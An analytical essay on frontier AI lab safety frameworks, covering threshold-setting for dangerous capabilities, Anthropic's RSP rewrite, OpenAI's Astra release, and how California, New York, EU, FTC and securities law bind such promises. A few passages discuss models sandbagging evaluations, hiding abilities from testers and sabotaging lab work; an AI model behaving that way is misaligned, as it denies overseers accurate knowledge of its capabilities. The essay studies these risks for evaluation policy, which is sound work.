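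OpenAI had little warning. Its framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but by August 18 it had not done so. It judged its new safeguards sufficient and released Astra on September 3, less than a month after its first announcement. The safeguards were substantial, and OpenAI estimated that its monitoring during training and testing added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. But outsiders had no standard written in advance to check the safeguards against.

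### Why more testing did not settle the biology question

OpenAI took 26 days to go from being unable to rule out Critical hacking ability to confirming it. Testers can check for hacking ability by letting a model attack their own machines and seeing whether it gets in. In biology, Anthropic has spent far longer in what Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the grey zone, where a lab can't make a good case that the risk is low or a broadly convincing case that it is high.

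The quick biology tests mostly measure knowledge, while the danger depends on whether an inexperienced person could do the physical work. Anthropic therefore supported an extensive trial involving real laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, so even a clear result would have applied to an older model.

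Small changes in a low success rate are hard to detect. Suppose 5% of novices complete a difficult laboratory task without a model and 10% complete it with one. The model has doubled the success rate, but researchers would need about 435 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They also can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they have to use a harmless task and argue that the skills carry over.

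Anthropic added safeguards of its own despite this uncertainty. It had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other labs and governments to act, but it found that its own doubts made its public case weak. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a lab would cross early enough to prevent serious risk, yet late enough for a campaign for global action to succeed. He expects that a lab that paused alone in the grey zone would mostly look as if it was raising a false alarm.

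### Choosing the score that triggers a response

Suppose a lab tests 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous. The dangerous models score 70 on average and the harmless ones 50, and in both groups the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The lab adds safeguards to every model that scores above some trigger.

| Trigger score | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Right if missing a danger is this many times as bad as a false alarm |
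|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 65 | 13.8 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 12.7 | 4 |
| 55 | 18.7 | 1.3 | 24.7 | 11 |
| 50 | 19.5 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 30 |

If the lab sets the trigger at 70, the average score of dangerous models, it misses half of them. Lowering the trigger to 65 catches almost four more and causes between three and four extra false alarms. Lowering it from 55 to 50 catches less than one more and causes 15 extra false alarms, but this is still worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is 30 times as bad as a false alarm. A lab that accepts that ratio should add safeguards to any model with more than about a 3% chance of being dangerous, which is one way to quantify "cannot rule out".

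The grey zone in this example can also be wide. Suppose the lab can argue that a model is safe only if the chance of danger is below 3%, and governments will act only if it is above 90%. The grey zone then runs from a score of 50 to about 78 and contains 55 of the 100 models, including 15 of the 20 dangerous ones. The lab could protect its own users from 19 of the dangerous models, but it could convince governments about only four.

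The danger score that triggers a response should depend on how much harm the response would do if it proved unnecessary. Filters do little harm beyond annoying some customers, so a lab should add them at a low score and accept many false alarms. Stopping training for months does much more harm, so it should require a higher score. A lab that ties one large response to one threshold has to compromise between a low trigger and a high one. It would do better to use several thresholds, for example adding filters at 50, tightening security at 55 and stopping training at 60.

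People who expect a missed danger to be catastrophic will want to pause much sooner. If missing a danger is 1,000 times as bad as pausing unnecessarily, the threshold for pausing should be about 32, and 96% of harmless models would reach it. The test would then hardly affect whether labs pause, and the real disagreement would be over whether anyone should build such models at all.

### The pressure not to find a danger

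A low threshold does little good if the people reading the scores are under strong pressure not to find that a model has reached it. Such a finding could have triggered a pause under Anthropic's old policy, and Karnofsky thought it could do the company extreme damage with little visible benefit to the public. He felt pressure to avoid that finding and to judge that safeguards were on track to be strong enough, but he doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable call.

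He is well placed to know, but he also led the rewrite that removed the costly response, and the pressure was one of his reasons. His assurance about the calls is harder to check, since this kind of bias can occur even when each decision looks reasonable. Staff may check a worrying result for mistakes but accept a reassuring one without checking it. OpenAI's procedure allows this, because its advisory group can order a deep dive when scores are high and take no further action when they are low. If staff lower each model's score by ten points by explaining away awkward results, a trigger of 50 works like a trigger of 60, and the lab in the example misses 3.2 dangerous models instead of 0.5. Ordering deep dives on a few randomly chosen models with low scores would help correct this.

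A lab can also change the rules instead of the scores. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that weapon-makers were more likely to get help through a jailbreak than by stealing a model. In July 2026, it decided that its automated-research threshold would not count as crossed if AI was greatly speeding up research but other factors kept overall progress from accelerating. Anthropic explained both changes, and both may be right. But the first made a standard easier to meet and the second made a threshold harder to cross, just when the question was becoming urgent.

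The record since then is mixed. OpenAI rated Astra Critical even though its framework required a halt at that rating, so labs don't always give in to the pressure. OpenAI's evidence was unusually clear, though, and the delay lasted only weeks. Zinner reported Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its automated-research threshold. By then, Anthropic's policy no longer required it to pause in a close race after such a finding. This fits Karnofsky's view that labs will be more candid when candour has milder consequences for them. But the same policy was already in force in August, when Anthropic reported that it had not met the threshold, a judgment that METR later questioned.

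Labs can also reduce the pressure by making the response more affordable in advance. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer note that Anthropic later dropped this promise and that no other lab they reviewed had made one.

### Would stated probabilities help?

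Collman and two colleagues reviewed five frameworks from 2025 or earlier, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, published their essay, though the three speak only for themselves. Their main complaint is that the labs wrote as if their tests would catch every danger. Google DeepMind, for example, described the safeguards it would apply to models "reaching" a threshold. Collman and colleagues say it should have written "assessed as reaching", because a model that crosses the threshold unnoticed would not get those safeguards.

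One paper that reviewed an Anthropic policy recommends that each lab estimate how likely its tests are to miss a dangerous ability, how likely its safeguards are to fail, how much risk comes from dangers nobody has thought of, and how much risk it would accept after doing everything it can. The policy left out highly persuasive models because Anthropic did not yet understand the risk well enough. The paper replies that a poorly understood risk calls for a wide estimate, since leaving it out amounts to treating it as negligible.

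Labs have since addressed part of this criticism. OpenAI's 2025 framework, which came out too late for the review, treats test results as a lower bound on a model's ability. If a model is sandbagging and OpenAI can't overcome it, the company will assume a conservative upper bound instead. In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of its models sabotaging its work "very low but not negligible". By August it was grading separate steps of its argument as "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and listing ways it might be wrong, such as models having stronger hidden abilities than it believes. The critics wanted estimates like these, but in numbers. They argue that even a rough number is more useful, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for very different action from a 2% or 0.2% chance.

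A lab could also use numbers to decide where to direct its effort. Suppose it thinks a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, that its tests would miss the danger 16% of the time, and that its safeguards would fail against 10% of the dangers it caught. Missed dangers then contribute 3.2 percentage points of risk and failed safeguards 1.7. If there is also a 5% chance of harm by a route nobody has considered (an example figure from Collman and colleagues), the total risk is just under 10%, about half of it from unforeseen routes. Halving the tests' miss rate would lower the total by only about 1.4 points, but a lab without these estimates might spend most of its effort on better tests.

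But staff who feel pressure to find that a model is safe will also feel pressure to give a low probability of catastrophe, and events will seldom prove them wrong. If a lab puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% a year and the true figure is 10%, it has a 59% chance of getting through five years without one. Collman and colleagues expect people to dispute the labs' figures and consider that part of the purpose, since critics could then challenge a specific claim. But someone who distrusts a lab's judgment that a risk is "very low" has little reason to trust its estimate of 2%.

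Labs could begin with probabilities that others can check. When a lab decides that a model is below a threshold, it could state the chance that outside testers will get the model over the trigger score within six months. After a few dozen such forecasts, anyone could check whether the outcomes it gave a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time. The lab could also measure how often its tests miss a hidden ability, by training some models to hide a known one and giving them to testers who don't know which models those are. If the testers missed the ability in three of 20 such models, the measured miss rate would be 15%. The true rate for dangerous models might well be higher, because a capable model that hid an ability without being trained to could do it better than one that researchers had trained.

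## What a broken promise costs in trust and in law

There is no direct measure of what a lab loses by breaking a safety promise. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on promises between individuals and from the share prices of companies that miss their forecasts.

### Broken, kept and exceeded promises

Ayelet Gneezy of the University of California, San Diego, and Nicholas Epley of the University of Chicago tested how people react when someone breaks, keeps or exceeds a promise. In one experiment, which Chicago Booth describes, 60 undergraduates earned money for each puzzle solved, up to 40 puzzles. They didn't have time to solve them all, so the researchers paired each student with a helper who promised to solve ten. Following the researchers' secret instructions, each helper solved five, ten or 15. Students harshly judged helpers who solved only five. They thought no better of those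 who solved 15 than of those who solved ten, although the extra puzzles earned them more money.

Two other sets of experiments gave the same result, according to Government Executive (2014). In one, people imagined that a friend had promised to comment on a paper. In the other, they recalled real promises. Chicago Booth Review's *Why businesses should work to keep their promises* gives happiness ratings on a scale from −5 to 5. People rated a broken promise at about −3 at the time and −2 looking back, a kept promise at 4 and 3, and an exceeded promise at 3 and 3.5. Keeping a promise rated five to seven points higher than breaking it, while exceeding it added at most half a point.

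If the public reacted to labs in this way, labs would benefit from announcing cautious dates. A lab that announces its median estimate keeps its promise half the time, so its average rating at the time would be between 0 and 0.5. If it announces a date it is 90% likely to meet, the average would be between 2.4 and 3.3. But every helper in the experiment promised to solve ten puzzles, so the students never had to choose between a helper who promised eight and solved nine and one who promised 12 and solved 11. A lab faces that kind of choice when it decides what to promise.

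The puzzle experiment was also small. Sixty students were split among three outcomes, and with about 20 in each group, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.9 standard deviations. They could easily have missed a modest reward for extra effort. A similar lopsidedness appears in a larger study on generosity, *It Pays to Be Nice, but Not Really Nice* (2015). Nadav Klein, Epley and colleagues asked 1,240 people in seven countries to judge someone who gave money to a stranger. People judged very selfish givers much more harshly than slightly selfish ones, but thought about as well of modestly generous givers as of extremely generous ones. That study involved no promises, so it supports the general pattern more than the specific result about promises.

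Gneezy also found that people are happier when someone beats their expectations than when someone meets them, according to Time. She says promises differ because people treat them as a social contract. If she is right, a lab could get credit for beating a date it had clearly labelled as a forecast, but not for beating one it had promised. This is a reason to publish a best estimate beside a firmer promise, as long as readers can tell the two apart.

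Chicago Booth's *You Are a Work in Progress* reports that Gneezy and Epley think their finding extends to companies. It probably extends to the few hundred people who read safety frameworks closely. A student in the experiment knew exactly what the helper had promised and could count the puzzles, but most of Anthropic's customers could not name one safety promise the company has made, so they won't notice when it breaks one.

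### Missed forecasts and share prices

Investors are more attentive. In *The Rewards to Meeting or Beating Earnings Expectations* (2002), Eli Bartov, Dan Givoly and Carla Hayn found that among companies with similar earnings, those that met or beat analysts' latest forecasts had a return almost 3% higher for the quarter than those that fell short. In the same year, Douglas Skinner and Richard Sloan found that investors in fast-growing companies punish a disappointment more than they reward a good surprise of the same size.

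Companies have learned to keep expectations low. In *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (2004), Scott Richardson, Siew Hong Teoh and Peter Wysocki described how analysts tend to start the year too optimistic and then lower their forecasts, often with the company's guidance, until the company can beat them. The pattern is strongest when the company or its managers are about to sell shares. A lab preparing to sell shares has a similar reason to choose safety promises it can easily keep.

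A heavy penalty for missing a target can also harm work that has no target. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). Of these, 80% said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to reach an earnings target, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if the company lost some value as a result. A lab under the same pressure to finish a promised safeguard might take engineers off safeguards it had not promised. Karnofsky's complaint that Anthropic concentrated on a few security measures and neglected many duller ones suggests that something like this has already happened.

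The penalty for missing an earnings target applies less well to safety commitments. Companies report earnings every quarter under common accounting rules, so a miss is hard to dispute. Labs judge for themselves whether they have met their safety goals, in phrases like "broadly achieved". More importantly, a fall in earnings hurts shareholders, while dropping a safeguard may help them by letting the lab release a model sooner. Investors could therefore reward a lab for breaking a safety promise, at least until something went wrong.

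### Was the Responsible Scaling Policy a promise?

When Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026, people disagreed about whether it had broken a promise. Habryka had previously asked employees about an earlier understanding that Anthropic would not advance the state of AI capabilities. He recalls them saying that any such promise had been vague, but that the RSP was an explicit, binding commitment that he should hold the company to.

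Critics held Hubinger to his earlier statement that the policy made clear when Anthropic would pause. He replied that he had only been describing the text, and that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by turning into regulation. Since that had become very unlikely, he thought people should put less faith in the original plan and that Anthropic was right to turn to transparency instead.

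Habryka disagreed, arguing that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the condition whenever it likes. The condition that mattered in the end was whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea, and the policy did not mention it. He thought the company should have described the RSP as an internal document that it published for transparency and might change at any time.

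Hubinger is right about the text, but Habryka has the stronger argument about what people were entitled to expect. "Anthropic will follow whatever policy is in force" and "Anthropic will pause if it lacks these safeguards" are different promises, and the company could be nearly certain of the first while doubting the second. To avoid confusion, staff could have said "Anthropic's policy is to do X", as one commenter later suggested. That wording is more informative than a stated intention and doesn't imply that the policy will never change.

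Karnofsky answered that people should judge a revision on its merits. He said that other large projects he had worked on had changed almost beyond recognition, and that he would never have agreed that the first RSP would change only in its details. A commenter called aysja objected that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the if-then commitments that were the point of the policy, and that some had made career decisions based on those commitments. Another commenter pointed out that Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has a financial interest in the company's success.

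If every revision is judged on its merits, the promise adds very little. Outsiders can rely only on the lab's judgment, as they could have without a promise. A fairer test is whether something changed that the lab could not reasonably have foreseen. By that test, Anthropic has a partial excuse. Few people in 2023 predicted that support for strict regulation would collapse, though it was easy to predict that rivals would keep developing AI.

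Mowshowitz wrote that almost nobody, himself included, thought Anthropic should pause just because it had once said it would. He also preferred an open retreat in February to a quiet change just before a release. But he thought the breach would make it harder for labs and governments to coordinate, because they need to believe one another's commitments. He now reads Anthropic's policy as a set of intentions, which readers can rely on only as far as they trust the company's leaders.

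Some critics already distrusted Anthropic and would not have trusted it much more if it had kept its policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, said he had never believed in the policy at all. A sceptical reader searched for a public prediction from him and found none, though another commenter recalled him making the argument to about 30 people at a 2024 gathering. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who studies present-day harms from AI, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety". She thought it had always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about the harm current AI can do, for example through everyday chatbot errors.

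### Who paid for the change

Anthropic's business did not visibly suffer. Its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, nine months after the rewrite. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that the sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, making it the largest public offering ever. Revenue had grown by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered this slow by the company's standards, but blamed a period when its models were weaker relative to competitors'. The rewrite could still have cost Anthropic something, since nobody could distinguish a loss of 1% of its valuation, or $15 billion, from the effects of everything else that influences the price.

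Anthropic faced far more visible consequences for keeping a different restriction. In the same month as the rewrite, it refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Companies across the industry have dropped other restrictions on military work. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that companies that once broadly prohibited such work now seek it. A lab comparing these cases would conclude that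 customers can punish it for keeping a restriction and may not notice when it drops one.

Anthropic's old allies did notice. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. On November 18, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a public protest. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using its safety branding to attract investors, employees and the public. It says the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and concludes that it "is not a safe AI company".

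The more than 1,000 signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the organisers specifically cited the loss of the unilateral commitments to pause. They also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the signatories as a rare coalition, and they do have little in common. Some want AI development to stop, while Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, founded a movement to speed it up, so it is hard to say how many signed because of a broken promise and how many because they distrust Anthropic's power. The word "quietly" does not fairly describe the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced and explained, but it describes the 2024 escape clause rather well, since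 that clause was in a footnote.

Anthropic had answered a similar charge in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned and accused it of gambling with people's lives. A spokesperson said that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company also pointed to its RSP, which the newspaper described as setting out when to slow development. That is still literally true, but the policy now requires a delay only in two narrow situations. Seven months after loosening the RSP, Anthropic could present it as evidence of caution to readers who were unlikely to know it had changed.

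Other labs' pledges may have lost more value than Anthropic's shares did. If the company that invented the RSP would not keep to it, outsiders have less reason to believe a rival with a weaker reputation. Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development encourages labs to loosen their commitments further. But pledges kept some value, since OpenAI restricted work on Astra six months later, as its framework required. It was sensible to trust labs less on open-ended pauses, which they have repeatedly weakened, and about as much as before on safeguards they can add in a few weeks.

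### What California requires

Reputation gives a lab little reason to keep a promise that few people remember, so the law matters more. California was the first US state to make safety frameworks binding, through SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer of frontier models must write and publish a safety framework, implement it and comply with it. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

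The framework has to address ten subjects, including how the lab sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches one, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. With each new frontier model, the lab must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outsiders took part in them. It sends the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. But the legislature let each lab choose its own thresholds and the strength of its safeguards, and the lab then has a legal duty to do what it promised.

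A lab can break this law in two main ways. It can fail to follow its own framework, or it can make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk or its compliance. The ban on false statements exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith, but the duty to follow the framework has no such exception. Suppose a lab commits in its framework to a safeguard that it honestly thinks it has a 60% chance of delivering on time. If the safeguard is late, the lab has not lied, but on a plain reading it has still broken the law. It could have avoided this by listing the safeguard as a goal and stating that it had a 60% chance of meeting it on time.

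A lab can also avoid a breach by changing its framework first. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need approval or have to give advance notice, and the new version can be weaker than the old one. Anthropic's February rewrite, though large, would satisfy this rule because the company published its reasons with the new text.

Anthropic lists the RSP alongside a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and the current RSP's introduction describes the policy as the company's "voluntary framework". Keeping the two separate allows Anthropic to set ambitious goals in the RSP without making each one a legal duty. The ban on misleading statements still applies to the RSP, because it covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk.

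California's attorney general enforces the law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

In February 2026, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in hacking capability. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against a misaligned model at that level, and said OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. If a regulator accepts this kind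 of answer, vague wording will be a lab's best legal defence. Labs should settle what such wording means before a model reaches the threshold, when they have less to gain from a particular reading.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. The state created an office in its Department of Financial Services to evaluate large developers. Its attorney general can sue a developer that makes false statements or fails to report as required, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, but members of the public can't sue under the act. Lawmakers originally set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they cut these to $1 million and $3 million in March 2026. The act takes effect on January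 1, 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so no lab can have violated it yet.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives them a recognised way to do so. Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Act's duties apply to all five companies.

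Signatories of that chapter write a safety framework with measurable risk tiers and criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including a safety margin. They agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under those criteria. This amounts to a promise to stop, much like the one Anthropic dropped from its RSP, although each company again sets its own criteria. A signatory must review its framework at least once a year. When it changes the framework, it must record what it changed and why, and give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days.

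The code also asks companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have already reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. No other rule comes as close to requiring companies to state how confident they are, though the estimate covers when the danger will arrive, not how likely the company is to be ready for it.

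| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Enforced by | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of yearly worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher |
| Time Anthropic would take to earn it, at its third-quarter rate | 8 minutes | 8 minutes, then 24 | 11 days |

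The Commission fines companies for breaking the AI Act, not the code itself, but a signatory that ignores its own framework loses its easiest way of showing that it has complied. For a company with annual revenue of $67 billion, four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, the largest possible fine would be about $2 billion. That is enough to affect a decision about delaying a model by a few days, but perhaps not one about delaying it for months.

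### Deceptive claims to consumers

In the United States, a lab can also face legal action over promises that aren't in any framework. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone.

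The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already enforced voluntary promises. American companies began publishing privacy policies in the 1990s, when few laws required them to, and the FTC took action against companies that broke their policies. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly made it public. A first offence of this kind usually brings an order to stop, not a fine. Breaking the order is much more expensive, and Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for doing so.

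Rewriting a promise before acting against it has not always protected a company. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' data, then rewrote its policy to allow sharing. The FTC treated it as unlawful to apply the new policy to people who had signed up under the old one. A lab that loosens its safeguards only for future models is in a stronger position, because customers can read the new policy before they use those models. That position would be weaker if the lab had used the old policy to sell a long contract.

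The FTC opened an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in 2026. On October 14 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for documents about safety incidents, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. On October 26, the day Anthropic published its share prospectus, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

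The FTC would have trouble building a case on a broken pledge to pause. It would need to show that the pledge mattered to customers, and most people choose a chatbot for its price or its abilities. A false claim such as "we monitor our agents for dangerous behaviour" would be easier to pursue, because a business might well buy the product because of it, and the FTC can check whether it was true when the company made it.

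### Promises to shareholders

Once a company sells shares to the public, investors can also sue it themselves. If its prospectus contains a materially false statement, or is misleading because of something it leaves out, buyers can recover their losses without proving that the company intended to deceive them. For statements the company makes after listing, whether in a financial report, a blog post or a safety policy, investors generally have to prove that it knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Congress also protects listed companies' forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings, but this protection doesn't cover forecasts made in an initial public offering.

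A lab's private estimate of its chances of keeping a commitment can decide a lawsuit by investors. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not unlawful just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can be misleading if the company leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. Suppose a lab announces that it believes it will finish a safeguard by July, while its engineers have told managers in writing that the chance is 10%. Investors could argue that the lab should have disclosed the engineers' estimate. If the lab had announced the 10% chance, they would not have that argument when it missed the July date.

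Engineers' estimates of whether a lab will keep a promise could become evidence in court. Lawyers may therefore advise a lab against collecting sealed forecasts from its engineers, even though these would help outsiders judge the lab's honesty. Publishing the forecasts with the promise removes most of this legal risk, because a plaintiff gains little from finding a document that agrees with the public statement.

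About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus cover risk factors, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reported that the company also warned that its stance on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic will bring in embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Investors who read the filing have no grounds to complain if Anthropic does not slow down on its own.

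Securities law also protects shareholders rather than the people harmed when a lab breaks a safety commitment. Shareholders can recover only what they lost, and they lose nothing if the share price rises when a lab drops a safeguard. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' profits against the interests of people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. Delaware law lets anyone holding at least $2 million of a listed company's shares sue over that balance. But courts generally defer to directors who made an informed decision and had no personal stake in it, and a person who is harmed by a model but owns no shares can't bring this kind of case.

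### How penalties change what labs promise

A penalty makes a promise easier to believe partly because it discourages labs from making promises they expect to break. Suppose a lab gains $10 million in goodwill from each promise and pays a penalty for each one it breaks. If the penalty is $1 million, the lab profits even from promises it is sure to break. If the penalty is $20 million, it profits on average only from promises it is more than 50% likely to keep, and at $100 million, more than 90%.

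Suppose the lab is considering ten safeguards, with chances of success of 50%, 55% and so on up to 95%. If breaking a promise costs $20 million, the lab promises nine of them, with an average chance of success of 75%. If it costs $100 million, the lab promises only the one with a 95% chance. Outsiders can then rely on that promise, but they hear nothing about the other nine safeguards. The higher cost may also make the lab work harder on what it has promised, which would raise its chances of success and let it promise somewhat more.

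By this measure, the penalties in California and New York are too small to deter the largest labs from making empty promises, unless a regulator counts many violations or bad publicity hurts the lab more than the fine. The EU's maximum penalty is large enough. But deterrence depends on the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If regulators punish one breach in ten, a $100 million fine deters a lab as much as a $10 million fine that is always imposed.

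Labs already have reason to be careful about what they put in writing. When California passed SB 53, one commenter worried that companies would avoid talking about catastrophic risk in case a court found a statement misleading. The law's good-faith exception should reassure an honest lab. The law also requires labs to cover ten subjects, which limits how much they can leave out, although they can still cover a subject in a few vague sentences.

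Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting all honest numerical forecasts, even those that prove wrong, and penalizing only breaches of a short list of firm commitments. They could also require 90 days' notice before a lab weakens one of those commitments. California's rule lets a lab wait up to 30 days after a change to explain it, and by then the lab may already have released a model that it would have had to hold back under the old terms.
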